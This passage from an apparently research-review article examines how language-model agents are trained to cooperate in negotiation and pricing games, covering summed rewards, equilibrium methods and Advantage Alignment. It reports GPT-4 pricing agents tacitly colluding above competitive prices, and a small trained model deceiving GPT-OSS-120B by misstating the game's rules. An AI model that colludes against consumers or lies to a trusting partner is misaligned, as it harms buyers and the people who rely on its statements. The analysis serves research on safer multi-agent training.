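| Two greedy agents | – | 27.5 each | 55.0 |

When paired with each other, the summed-reward agents scored within 0.1 points of the maximum. Against a greedy agent, they earned almost two-thirds less, and did worse than they would have by being greedy themselves. The greedy agent earned only 0.7 points more than a summed-reward agent earns when paired with another, while its summed-reward partner earned 32.4 points less.

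An agent that yields with a losing hand and claims everything with a winning one should average 25 points against a greedy partner. The reported average was 17.5, which suggests that the summed-reward agents also gave up coins when they had the winning hand. If the greedy agent always claims ten, the two averages imply that the summed-reward agent got about 3.4 coins with a winning hand instead of 5. The unfamiliar partner's messages may have misled it, or it may have learned to claim less when its partner seemed to want more.

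More training against greedy partners might not solve the problem. If the agent yields, the pair earns 25 + 52.5 = 77.5 points, and if it becomes greedy too, they earn only 55. The sum therefore rewards the agent for letting itself be exploited. Retaliation could raise the sum only if it led the partner to behave better in later rounds, which won't happen if the partner's greedy strategy is fixed. Conditional cooperation needs a different learning rule or a reward that distinguishes betrayal from generosity.

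Pairs with one agent of each kind also show why the total is a poor measure of mutual welfare. They have a higher total than two greedy agents, so replacing one greedy agent with a generous one counts as an improvement by this measure, even though the generous agent gets 10 points less than the greedy agent it replaced.

The training program also has to know both payoffs. This is easy in a game with published rules, but two companies' agents would have to rely on each other's reports or on estimates, and an agent that benefits from its partner's altruism has a reason to exaggerate how much it values something.

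### Two winners and a losing public

Even if neither agent exploits the other, both can gain at the expense of someone outside the game. Price-fixing is the standard example. In the face-cream game that Conchello Vendrell and colleagues used, the two firms did best when both charged $185 for a product that cost $70. Competition authorities would call this a cartel, but it counts as perfect cooperation if cooperation is measured by the sum of the players' payoffs.

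The figures for that game fit a linear demand curve that reaches zero at a price of $300, so we can estimate the harm. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

| Price | Firms' joint profit over five rounds | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $185 | **$330,600** | $165,300 | $495,900 |
| $70 | $0 | **$661,300** | **$661,300** |

Buyers lose $496,000 under the cartel price compared with selling at cost, and the firms gain only two-thirds of that. The rest is lost because some people who would have bought the cream at a lower price go without.

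Agents can reach high prices even when they aren't rewarded for the partner's payoff. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The researchers told each agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit and never suggested colluding. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that their competitor was a program. Each received past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next decision.

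Prices settled above the competitive level in 21 runs with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the firms' joint profit came close to what a monopolist would earn. The other mentioned that firms usually sell more at lower prices, and it led to lower prices. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

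When a competitor cut or raised its price, the agents tended to do the same, though this effect faded over several periods. They also wrote in their notes about the danger of price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers returned to early points in the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change, so the written concern was at least part of the cause of the higher prices.

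This is a hard case for any method that aims at cooperation between two agents, because the pattern of reward and punishment is a form of conditional cooperation that helps the firms but harms everyone else. The pattern also isn't limited to prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents choosing quantities of several goods divided the market between them.

Lu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models in a similar pricing game. With a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, GPT-4o without fine-tuning set prices close to the monopoly level. The rational version charged less, and the moral version charged least, though still more than the competitive price. With a prompt that emphasized competition, the rational version charged the competitive price, and the moral version charged significantly less.

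These results are good for buyers, but the moral formula doesn't explain them. Its Kantian term is the profit the firm would make if the other firm charged the same price, which is highest at the monopoly price. The formula doesn't include consumers, so it should push prices up. The model may instead have learned a looser association between morality and low prices, which would be an unreliable way to protect consumers.

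### Subtracting the cost to others

The obvious remedy is to include the harm to outsiders in the reward. Economists call such harm an externality. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, propose a reward of this kind, called SEPO:

$$J = u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x$$

Here u is the agent's own payoff, e is how much adversarial opponents gain at its expense, c measures harmful coordination with a collusive partner, and x is the externality. The λ values are weights set separately for each game.

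In principle, adding an externality term answers the objection. Suppose the face-cream firms maximized their joint profit plus v times the consumer surplus. The best price would then be (370 − 300v)/(2 − v) dollars, which is $185 at v = 0 and $70 at v = 1. At v = 0.5, the price is still $147, so too small a weight leaves much of the cartel's markup in place.

Arumugam and colleagues tested SEPO with two models of about 4 billion parameters, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. They first trained the models to imitate expert strategies, then trained them with a form of GRPO using the new reward. The games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma, auctions, two negotiation games and a small version of poker. Poker is zero-sum, so they gave collusion and externalities no weight in that game.

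The measured externality in the other games changed as follows, with lower numbers being better:

| Game and model | Untrained | After imitation | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemma | 0.155 | **0.153** | 0.159 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen | **0.146** | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| Auction, Gemma | 0.380 | **0.208** | **0.208** |
| Auction, Qwen | 0.490 | 0.344 | **0.255** |
| Negotiation over several items, Gemma | 0.70 | **0.56** | 0.60 |
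| Negotiation over one sum, Qwen | 0.70 | **0.57** | 0.60 |

Four of the six results are better than the untrained model's, but imitation accounts for most of that improvement. The SEPO stage reduced the externality in two cases, left it unchanged in one and increased it in three.

The method succeeded more clearly at reducing exploitability. In the prisoner's dilemma, the amount adversaries gained from Qwen fell from 5.0 to 1.25, and in the single-sum negotiation it fell from 1.5 to zero. But Gemma's exploitability in the prisoner's dilemma was no lower than the untrained model's, and the paper gives conflicting figures for it, 0.703 in a table and 0.625 in the text.

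Arumugam and colleagues' most striking result is that Gemma's safety score in the negotiation over several items rose from −0.32 to +2.19. This score is J, so it includes the agent's own payoff, which rose by 81%. Exploitability got slightly worse and the lower externality contributed only about 0.18 points, so nearly all the improvement must come from the higher payoff or the collusion measure, which the paper does not report separately. The main results for the negotiation games also use whichever version suited each model better. In the version left out for each model, the untrained model had the best safety score.

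A problem with the training procedure may explain why the externality term had so little effect. GRPO compares several games with the same opponent and learns only from the differences between their scores. Suppose two games score 3 and 1, and the program subtracts the same externality penalty of 0.5 from both. The scores become 2.5 and 0.5, but each is still 1 point from the average, so the penalty doesn't affect training.

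Arumugam and colleagues recognize this problem and say they avoid it by measuring exploitability separately for each game. But they describe the collusion and externality penalties as shared between games, and the published algorithm subtracts one combined penalty from all of them. Although they compare the games round by round, the penalty still cancels because it is the same for every game in a round. If the program follows the published algorithm, it trains the model on the payoff alone.

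Their own check is inconclusive. Exploitability in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.33 ± 0.02 when they compared whole games and 0.312 ± 0.011 when they compared rounds, a difference within the margins of error. They also report no results for a model trained on payoff alone, which would show whether the penalties have any effect.

The externality measures would not detect a cartel. Arumugam and colleagues define an externality as harm outside the interaction between the two players. But in the prisoner's dilemma they measure how far the players' own welfare falls short of the best possible, and in negotiation they count how often talks break down. Two firms that agree on a high price would score well on both measures. To address collusion, the reward would need to include consumer surplus or a close substitute, calculated separately for each game so that it can affect training.

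The designer of a simulation can calculate this number because they know the demand. A real firm, like the agents in Fish and colleagues' study, sees only its own sales and everyone's prices, so it would have to estimate what its buyers lost. It would also have little reason to do so, since giving consumers full weight in the face-cream game would reduce its profit to zero. Pressure to consider consumers would have to come from outside the firm, for instance from antitrust law. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who told an antitrust conference in 2026 that a company can't claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

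## What seeking an equilibrium does and does not guarantee

Rewarding an agent for its partner's payoff changes the agent's objective. Other methods are designed to find a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The value of that stability depends on who the players are.

Cai and colleagues sort the research on games and alignment by three problems: people's preferences differ, an AI system's objectives can conflict, and values and environments change over time. They find that methods that learn from preferences have stronger formal guarantees than much of the work on social interaction, which would include dialogue between two agents.

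### Two models and one judge

Standard training from human feedback gives each answer a single score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often people will prefer one answer to the other. Single scores can't represent preferences that form a cycle. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of advice on how to spend a Sunday. People might prefer outdoor activities to reading, reading to television, and television to outdoor activities. A group can have such preferences even if each member ranks the options consistently.

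Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers A, B and C. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the scores with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. They then looked for the policy

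$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

A policy π is a version of the language model, and P(π ≻ π′) is the share of comparisons in which π's answers beat those of a rival version π′. The formula picks the version that does best against its toughest rival. In the example, this version gives each answer a third of the time.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
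|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Always B | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Always C | 67% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Equal mix | 50% | 50% | 50% | **50%** |

No rival can beat the equal mix more than half the time. Munos and colleagues add that the equilibrium responds smoothly to changes in the population. In their example, which is a similar circle, a slight change in the size of one group makes a model trained on scores switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities shift only about as much as the group sizes do.

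The equilibrium can be hard to find. If preferences form a cycle and developers repeat DPO training, the model comes to give almost the same answer every time, the next comparisons favour whatever beats that answer, and the model shifts towards the new winner. Some other methods also keep cycling, although the average of all the model versions they produce approaches the equilibrium. To use that average, a developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each reply.

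Munos and colleagues stabilize training by penalizing the model for moving away from its initial version, as does the later method *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO). The penalized game has a unique solution, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium, where better answers become more likely but worse ones keep some probability.

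But this solution can lose more than half its comparisons with another model. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the initial model gives A 10% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the solution gives A 23% of the time and wins 42% of comparisons with a model that always gives A.

COMAL solves the penalized game, treats the result as the new initial model, and repeats. In the two-answer example, the share of A rises to 23%, 45%, 69% and 86% over the first four rounds and continues towards 100%. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the method converges if some equilibrium gives a positive probability to every answer the initial model could write. Taken literally, this condition is demanding, because even gibberish would have to win half its comparisons with the equilibrium. The example doesn't meet the condition but converges anyway, so the condition may be stricter than the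 method needs.

### COMAL's win rates

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained two models on 64,000 instructions and compared COMAL with other methods. They used an equal mix of two reward models as the judge, meant to imitate differences between human raters. The table includes IPO, a method that trains directly on preferences.

| Rival | COMAL's win rate, Llama-3-8B | COMAL's win rate, Qwen2.5-7B |
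|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Repeated IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |

These leads are much clearer than in the 2024 version of *COMAL*, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its closest rival in 51.3% of comparisons.

However, the same judge supplied the training data and decided the comparisons. When GPT-4 judged the two models on two standard tests, repeated IPO did better than COMAL in three of the four results. On Arena-Hard, for example, the Llama model scored 43.8 with repeated IPO and 41.3 with COMAL. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues reply that this test compares every model with one fixed opponent, which is not what COMAL trains for. This is a fair point, because in the circle of three answers, the equal mix wins only half its comparisons with A, while a model that always gives C wins two-thirds.

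The win rates also don't establish that COMAL reached an equilibrium. No possible rival can beat an equilibrium, including those nobody has trained. Cai and colleagues describe the duality gap, which adds up how much the best possible rivals could gain on each side and is zero only at an equilibrium. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues measured such a gap in a game with three answers, where COMAL was the only method they tested that closed it. For a full language model, finding the best possible rival is itself a training problem.

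### Winning comparisons without raising welfare

Even an exact equilibrium guarantees only that a model wins a certain share of comparisons against its rivals. Cai and colleagues therefore define alignment in these games as not being dominated by any rival, rather than as maximizing anyone's utility.

The difference can be large because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 51% of people rate their satisfaction with A at 6 and with B at 5, while the other 49% rate A at 0 and B at 10. A wins 51% of comparisons, so the equilibrium is always to give A. Average satisfaction is 3.06 with A and would be 7.45 with B.

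The training objective may leave out the dialogue partner's interests. If a model negotiates for a buyer and the judge rates its messages from the buyer's point of view, the message that no alternative can beat may be one that deceives the seller, because P(π ≻ π′) doesn't include the seller's losses.

### Computing what tone to take

In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) treated a conversation as a game between two language models. At each turn, the player's action is an instruction from a short list, such as "use a submissive tone", and the model then writes a message that follows it. The same instruction can lead to different messages, so the game involves chance. Both players see all the messages, but their preferences and instructions stay private. When the conversation ends, another language model reads it and works out each player's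 payoff.

The researchers tried three kinds of conversation:

- When scheduling a meeting, the players choose which day to propose. Each gets the value it places on the agreed day, or nothing if they don't agree.
- When trading fruit, they choose a tone. Each gets the increase in the value of its basket.
- In a debate, they choose to appeal to logic, credibility or emotion, and a judge scores the arguments 0 or 1.

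A program called a solver then computes an equilibrium using counterfactual regret minimization. It plays through the game many times, records how much better each alternative action would have done at each decision, and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. The resulting strategy might be to sound submissive 60% of the time and calm 40%. During a real conversation, the program picks an instruction at random with these probabilities and adds it to the model's prompt, without changing the model's weights.

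The table gives the average results for 200 generated games of each kind.

| Conversation | Gain from using the solver when neither player does | Gain from abandoning it when both do |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

A player gains by adopting the solver's advice and would gain little by dropping it, so the advice is close to an equilibrium. Both columns give only the payoff of the player who switches. They don't show whether the partner in a fruit trade also did better, so they aren't evidence of mutual welfare.

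The equilibrium also holds only for the list of instructions given to the solver. Gemp and colleagues began one fruit-trading experiment with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and the equilibrium favoured "submissive". They then sampled new instructions to find a good reply to that equilibrium, and the best they found was "angry". Once "angry" was on the list, the solver had to compute a new equilibrium. People can say anything in a conversation, so any list will leave out some tones and tactics.

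To avoid solving every new game, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the solver's advice. They calculated that a player should choose a model guided by this network over an unguided one about 76% of the time in fruit trading but only 44% of the time in scheduling, where the predicted advice seems to have been worse than no advice.

Gemp and colleagues left training language models on such strategies to future work. Lu and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4o on computed strategies, but the game was a prisoner's dilemma without conversation.

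### Why self-play works in zero-sum games

Self-play has a strong theoretical basis in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose player 1 averages v points a round while both players keep adjusting their strategies, and both have low regret, meaning that no fixed strategy would have earned either player more than a small amount ε extra per round.

Player 1's low regret means that no strategy could average more than v + ε against player 2's average strategy. Because the game is zero-sum, player 2's low regret means that no strategy could hold player 1's average strategy below v − ε. The two average strategies therefore form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least that value against any opponent.

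This argument fails in general-sum games, where player 2's low regret limits only what player 2 could have gained, and player 1's payoff could be anything. In a game like fruit trading, the solver that Gemp and colleagues used is guaranteed only to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker solution in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied zero-sum self-play to language models. A single model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. The winner scores 1 and the loser −1. Because some roles are easier (moving first helps in tic-tac-toe), the program compares each result with the average for that role. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

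Self-play with the correction raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to only 39.7%. Self-play therefore improved skills that are useful outside the games.

The training did not clearly bring the model to an equilibrium. During training, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against slightly earlier versions of itself, but even a bad player wins about half its games against a near-copy. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the trained model won 54.3% of tic-tac-toe games but only 33.2% of negotiations. An equilibrium strategy should win at least as often as it loses, averaged over both roles, so unless many of the negotiations were draws, the model was still far from an equilibrium.

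The negotiation game also shows a drawback of making every interaction zero-sum. Even a deal that leaves both players better off is scored as a win for one of them or a draw. Liao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they rewarded a model for its lead over its partner. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured reasoning and wins rather than partners' welfare, and suggest cooperative games for future work.

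Zero-sum training makes more sense when developers want one side to lose. Cai and colleagues describe safety methods in which an attacking model searches for prompts that produce harmful answers, and a defending model learns to resist those prompts.

### Equilibria that leave both players worse off

In general-sum games, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for mutual welfare. A repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round after each one illustrates both points.

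| Strategy both players use | Payoff for each | Best possible payoff against this partner | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | Yes |

Both players do well while they cooperate unconditionally, but that arrangement isn't stable. Mutual defection is stable, although it gives each player only a third as much.

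Stability alone is a poor basis for ranking these pairs, because two defectors get the same perfect score on Gemp and colleagues' test as two players who use tit-for-tat. Always defecting is also safe against an exploitative partner, so a low exploitability score doesn't distinguish an agent that protects its cooperation from one that never cooperates.

Better convergence would not help either. The greedy agents that Piche and colleagues trained in Trust-and-Split had already converged on a bad equilibrium.

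Two companies could each train an agent to an equilibrium and still find that the agents do badly together, because the agents may have learned strategies from different equilibria. If an agent trained to play tit-for-tat meets one trained to defect, they get 9 and 14 points, for a total of 23 instead of the 60 they would earn by cooperating. Each would have done better by switching to the other's strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired.

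Gemp and colleagues recognize that rational agents can produce poor results for a group, and they want agents that are "both rational, but also generate high welfare". Finding the equilibria with the highest welfare is still an active research problem, especially with many players. For two learning agents, opponent shaping is another way to reach equilibria like mutual tit-for-tat. It trains each agent to account for how its actions change the other's behaviour.

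## Conditional cooperation and resistance to exploitation

Two tit-for-tat players earn as much together as two unconditional cooperators, but a greedy partner gains far less from a tit-for-tat player than from an unconditional cooperator. Piche and colleagues call an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. An agent that never cooperates meets this standard, so they also want their agents to achieve high joint payoffs.

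Three kinds of partner are enough to tell the basic strategies apart. The table gives an agent's average payoff per round over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Agent's strategy | Against a copy | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Always defect | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

A test against defectors alone would rank the selfish agent first, and a test against copies of the agent alone would not distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation. Against a defector, tit-for-tat scores only a tenth of a point per round less than constant defection, because it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later one. Constant cooperators test restraint, because an agent can cooperate with its copies, punish defectors and still exploit a partner that never retaliates.

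Partners that learn are a harder test than simple defectors, because a new agent trained for its own payoff against a frozen one may find weaknesses that a simple defector would miss.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Naive training treats the partner as fixed. Jakob Foerster and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2018 with an algorithm called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, credit with introducing opponent shaping. A naive learner changes its own weights θ₁ to raise its expected payoff V¹(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead raises

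$$V^1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \alpha\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big).$$

The expression after the plus sign is the partner's next naive update, with step size α. It depends on θ₁ because the agent's behavior determines which changes would increase the partner's reward. If the agent reciprocates both cooperation and defection, cooperating becomes more rewarding for the partner, so its next update moves towards cooperation. LOLA's objective includes the agent's benefit from that shift, while the naive objective does not.

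Small LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the experiment as a case of learning programs rediscovering strategies game theorists already knew.

LOLA is impractical for language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) points out that LOLA requires the partner's learning rule, looks only one update ahead, and relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives. Its computation also grows with the square of the number of weights, which is 49 billion billion for a model with 7 billion weights.

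Duque and colleagues found a way to estimate the agent's influence that takes less computation. They assume that each agent learns to maximize its own expected payoff, and that the partner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the payoff the partner can expect after that action. With β = 1, an action worth 3 points is about 2.7 times as likely as one worth 2. A higher β makes the partner respond more strongly to differences in payoff.

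Suppose the partner did something in an earlier round that turned out well for the agent. The agent would benefit if the partner did it more often, and the partner will do so if it expects to gain more from it. That gain includes how the agent treats the partner in later rounds, so the agent should reward the partner now for the earlier help. If the partner's action turned out badly for the agent, the same argument favors acting against the partner's interests.

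This reasoning leads to a product of two advantages, the agent's in the earlier round and the partner's in the current one. Advantage Alignment adds the product to the agent's own advantage in the usual reinforcement learning formula:

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

A¹ is the agent's advantage, A² is the partner's, t is the current round, and k is an earlier one. The discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight. The formula uses only quantities that training already estimates for the two players, so the program doesn't need to simulate the partner's next update.

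Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the partner's network, LOLA's update also has the form of a policy gradient with products of the two players' advantages. The two algorithms therefore rely on a similar mechanism but compute it differently.

### How the update depends on the past

The table assumes β = 1, γ = 0.9, and a cooperative act with an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. It shows the result for three values of the agent's advantage in the previous round, ignoring earlier rounds.

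| Agent's previous advantage | Own advantage now | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = +4.86 | **+3.86** |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | **−1.00** |
| −2 | −1 | 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × −2) = −4.86 | **−5.86** |

Training makes the cooperative act more likely after a good round and much less likely after a bad one. Naive training would use −1 in all three cases. Adding the two players' advantages would give +2 in all three cases, which leads to unconditional cooperation. Advantage Alignment in effect varies the weight on the partner's interests, which here is 1.62 after the good round, zero after the neutral one and −1.62 after the bad one.

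The added term is always zero in the first round, when there is no past to reward or punish. Cooperating first can still become worthwhile, because the agent's own advantage includes its payoffs in later rounds. Once partners reciprocate, defecting early loses the agent more than it gains.

An advantage measures whether a round went better than usual, not whether the partner cooperated. An agent that has just exploited its partner also has a positive past advantage, so the formula favors treating the partner well next. If both agents settle into a routine, their advantages shrink toward zero, and so does the added term.

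Duque and colleagues prove that the term contributes nothing when two agents are already in a Nash equilibrium. They present this as a strength, because the method doesn't disturb stable cooperation. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the term can't move agents out of it once they have fully settled there, so it has to lead them towards cooperation before then.

The scale of the payoffs also matters, because doubling every payoff doubles the agent's own advantage but quadruples the added term, which is a product of two advantages. Piche and colleagues therefore rescale the payoffs and choose β separately for each game. They tried 0.5, 1 and 2, and kept the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play: 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β is too large, an agent can increase the added term by making its own advantages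 negative, since two negative numbers have a positive product.

In their original experiments with small networks, Duque and colleagues trained agents on 16-round prisoner's dilemmas. Over ten runs, the agents consistently learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid. Each gets 1 point for picking up any coin but loses 3 when the other player takes a coin of their color. The trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect did not exploit them.

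### Adapting the method to language models

Piche and colleagues combined Advantage Alignment with the form of GRPO that compares complete games from the same random starting conditions. The shared conditions matter because luck affects scores. In Trust-and-Split, suppose two agents always give the coins to whoever values them more, and Alice has the winning hand in seven of ten rounds in one game but only three in another. She scores 700 in the first game and 300 in the second. If both games are compared with a shared average of 500, her moves appear 200 points better than average in the first and 200 points worse in the second, although she played equally well in both.

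The researchers avoid this by giving all the games in a group the same random seed, the number that determines how the program deals the hands. They also keep a buffer of the agent's past versions. In each game, the agent has a 50% chance of playing against one of these instead of its current version. Without older partners, an agent can learn to do well against its latest version and forget how to deal with others. Each saved version is a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) on top of the same base model, so storing many of them takes little space. A run took 6 to 48 hours on a single GPU, depending on the game.

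The update uses both agents' advantages, so training requires access to both agents' payoffs. After training, the agent needs only the information the game gives it. A company could therefore train an agent in simulations and use it with partners whose payoffs are unknown, provided the simulated partners resemble the real ones closely enough.

### Play with copies, cooperators and defectors

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eight times in each game. They then had each trained agent play 256 games with each type of partner.

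In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with opponents that always cooperated. Against opponents that always defected, they lost a little in the first round and then defected. In a separate set of three runs, their average payoff with copies was 2.96, close to the 3 points that steady cooperation brings.

The table shows the average payoffs per round in the other two games. The cooperators and defectors in Split No-Comm follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, which requires conversation, the cooperators are the agents trained on the summed reward, and the defectors are those trained on their own payoff.

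| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |

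(The 127.5 follows from the rules of the game.)

Defectors gain very little from the trained agents. In Trust-and-Split, an Advantage Alignment agent gets 1.3 points less against a defector than it would by being greedy, while a cooperator gets 10 points less. In Split No-Comm, the Advantage Alignment agent loses 0.5 points and the cooperator loses 14.2.

The defectors' own scores matter even more for cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, a defector scores only 30.0 points against an Advantage Alignment agent, while two Advantage Alignment agents score 41.6 each, so even a selfish partner has a reason to cooperate.

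In one published game, Bob claims the coins greedily despite having the losing hand, and Alice, the trained agent, punishes him by claiming greedily in round 7. She cooperates again in round 9, after Bob resumes cooperating. In a game of Split No-Comm, Alice defects for two rounds after a single defection, so the learned strategy is not exact tit-for-tat.

The trained agents show less restraint with partners that never retaliate. In Split No-Comm, they earn 6.5 points more from a cooperator than two cooperators would earn from each other, and the partner loses 24.8. In Trust-and-Split, they earn 44.9 points to their partner's 37.1, both less than the 49.9 that two cooperators earn. These results are robust for the trained agent but poor for mutual welfare. The update favors returning good treatment, but the agent's own payoff is still part of its reward, so it has little reason to hold back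 with a partner that accepts any split.

The averages include two runs out of eight in each game that ended in greedy play. If those two agents scored the same as defectors when they played copies of themselves, the other six must have averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, or roughly 93% of the maximum in each game. Including the failed runs also makes the successful agents look more exploitative toward cooperators than they were. If the two failed agents in Split No-Comm exploited cooperators as fully as a defector would, the other six averaged about 131 points to their partners' 114, which is still more than their share, but a much smaller gap than the overall average suggests.

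In the tests against defectors, however, including greedy runs makes the average look more robust, because an agent that always claims everything has nothing to lose to another greedy agent.

### Which parts of the training matter

Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained three agents for each variant. The table shows the payoff when agents played copies of themselves.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
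|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 111.4 ± 17.0 | 41.3 ± 8.1 |
| No past agents | 2.84 ± 0.14 | 82.7 ± 0.2 | 42.1 ± 0.5 |
| No shared-seed baseline | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 108.3 ± 17.3 | 27.0 ± 1.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 83.5 ± 2.8 | 29.0 ± 0.9 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term is essential in all three games. Without past agents, training in Split No-Comm ends in greedy play, but results in Trust-and-Split are just as good and vary much less between runs. The shared-seed baseline makes a large difference only in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make the scores noisier. It has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no random starting conditions.

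A developer could also just tell a model to reciprocate. Piche and colleagues gave an untrained model detailed instructions to play tit-for-tat, including what counts as cooperation and defection in each game. In Trust-and-Split, for example, cooperating meant being honest about its hand and claiming no coins when that hand lost. The model played much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not cooperate robustly in the two division games. A more capable model might follow the same instructions better, so this comparison doesn't show that reciprocity always requires training.

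### Partners that learn to exploit

In the hardest test, one agent stays frozen while another trains against it to maximize its own payoff. Piche and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its partner, and the gap between their payoffs kept growing. The researchers repeated the experiment three times.

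The small trained model sometimes won by misstating the rules. Suppose it has scissors, GPT-OSS-120B has rock, and both models know this. The trained model says that scissors beat rock, so the coins are worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepts this. In a published example, GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning works through the arithmetic of dividing the coins but does not consider that the trained model might be deceiving it.

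Agents trained in self-play on their own payoff told the truth about their hands because their greedy partners ignored the answer. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, acts on what its partner tells it, so an agent can increase its own payoff by lying to it. The shopkeeper and the face-cream firm in GameTalk similarly profited from trusting partners.

A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, ended similarly, with exploitation beginning after about 150 steps. The run cost around $300 in model access fees. These experiments show that a larger model isn't automatically safe from a small one that trains against it. Because both OpenAI models used low reasoning effort, the experiments don't show how well either would do with higher reasoning effort.

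Piche and colleagues then froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them to maximize their own payoff. Over eight runs, the new agents learned to cooperate instead of finding a way to exploit their partners. The same kind of selfish training had produced the lies to GPT-OSS-120B, so the different result must come largely from the partner's behavior.

This is the best evidence that conditional cooperation can both protect an agent and benefit its partner. The new agents received no reward for their partner's welfare. They cooperated because doing so brought them more reward than any other response they found.

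### How reliable the training is

Piche and colleagues describe two of eight runs as unstable overall, although their training curves show only one such run in the prisoner's dilemma. In the failed runs, the probabilities used in training drifted away from those the model had used to generate its text. The updates became less accurate, and the models often stopped following the required output format. These failures may therefore be due as much to unstable training as to the incentives in the games.

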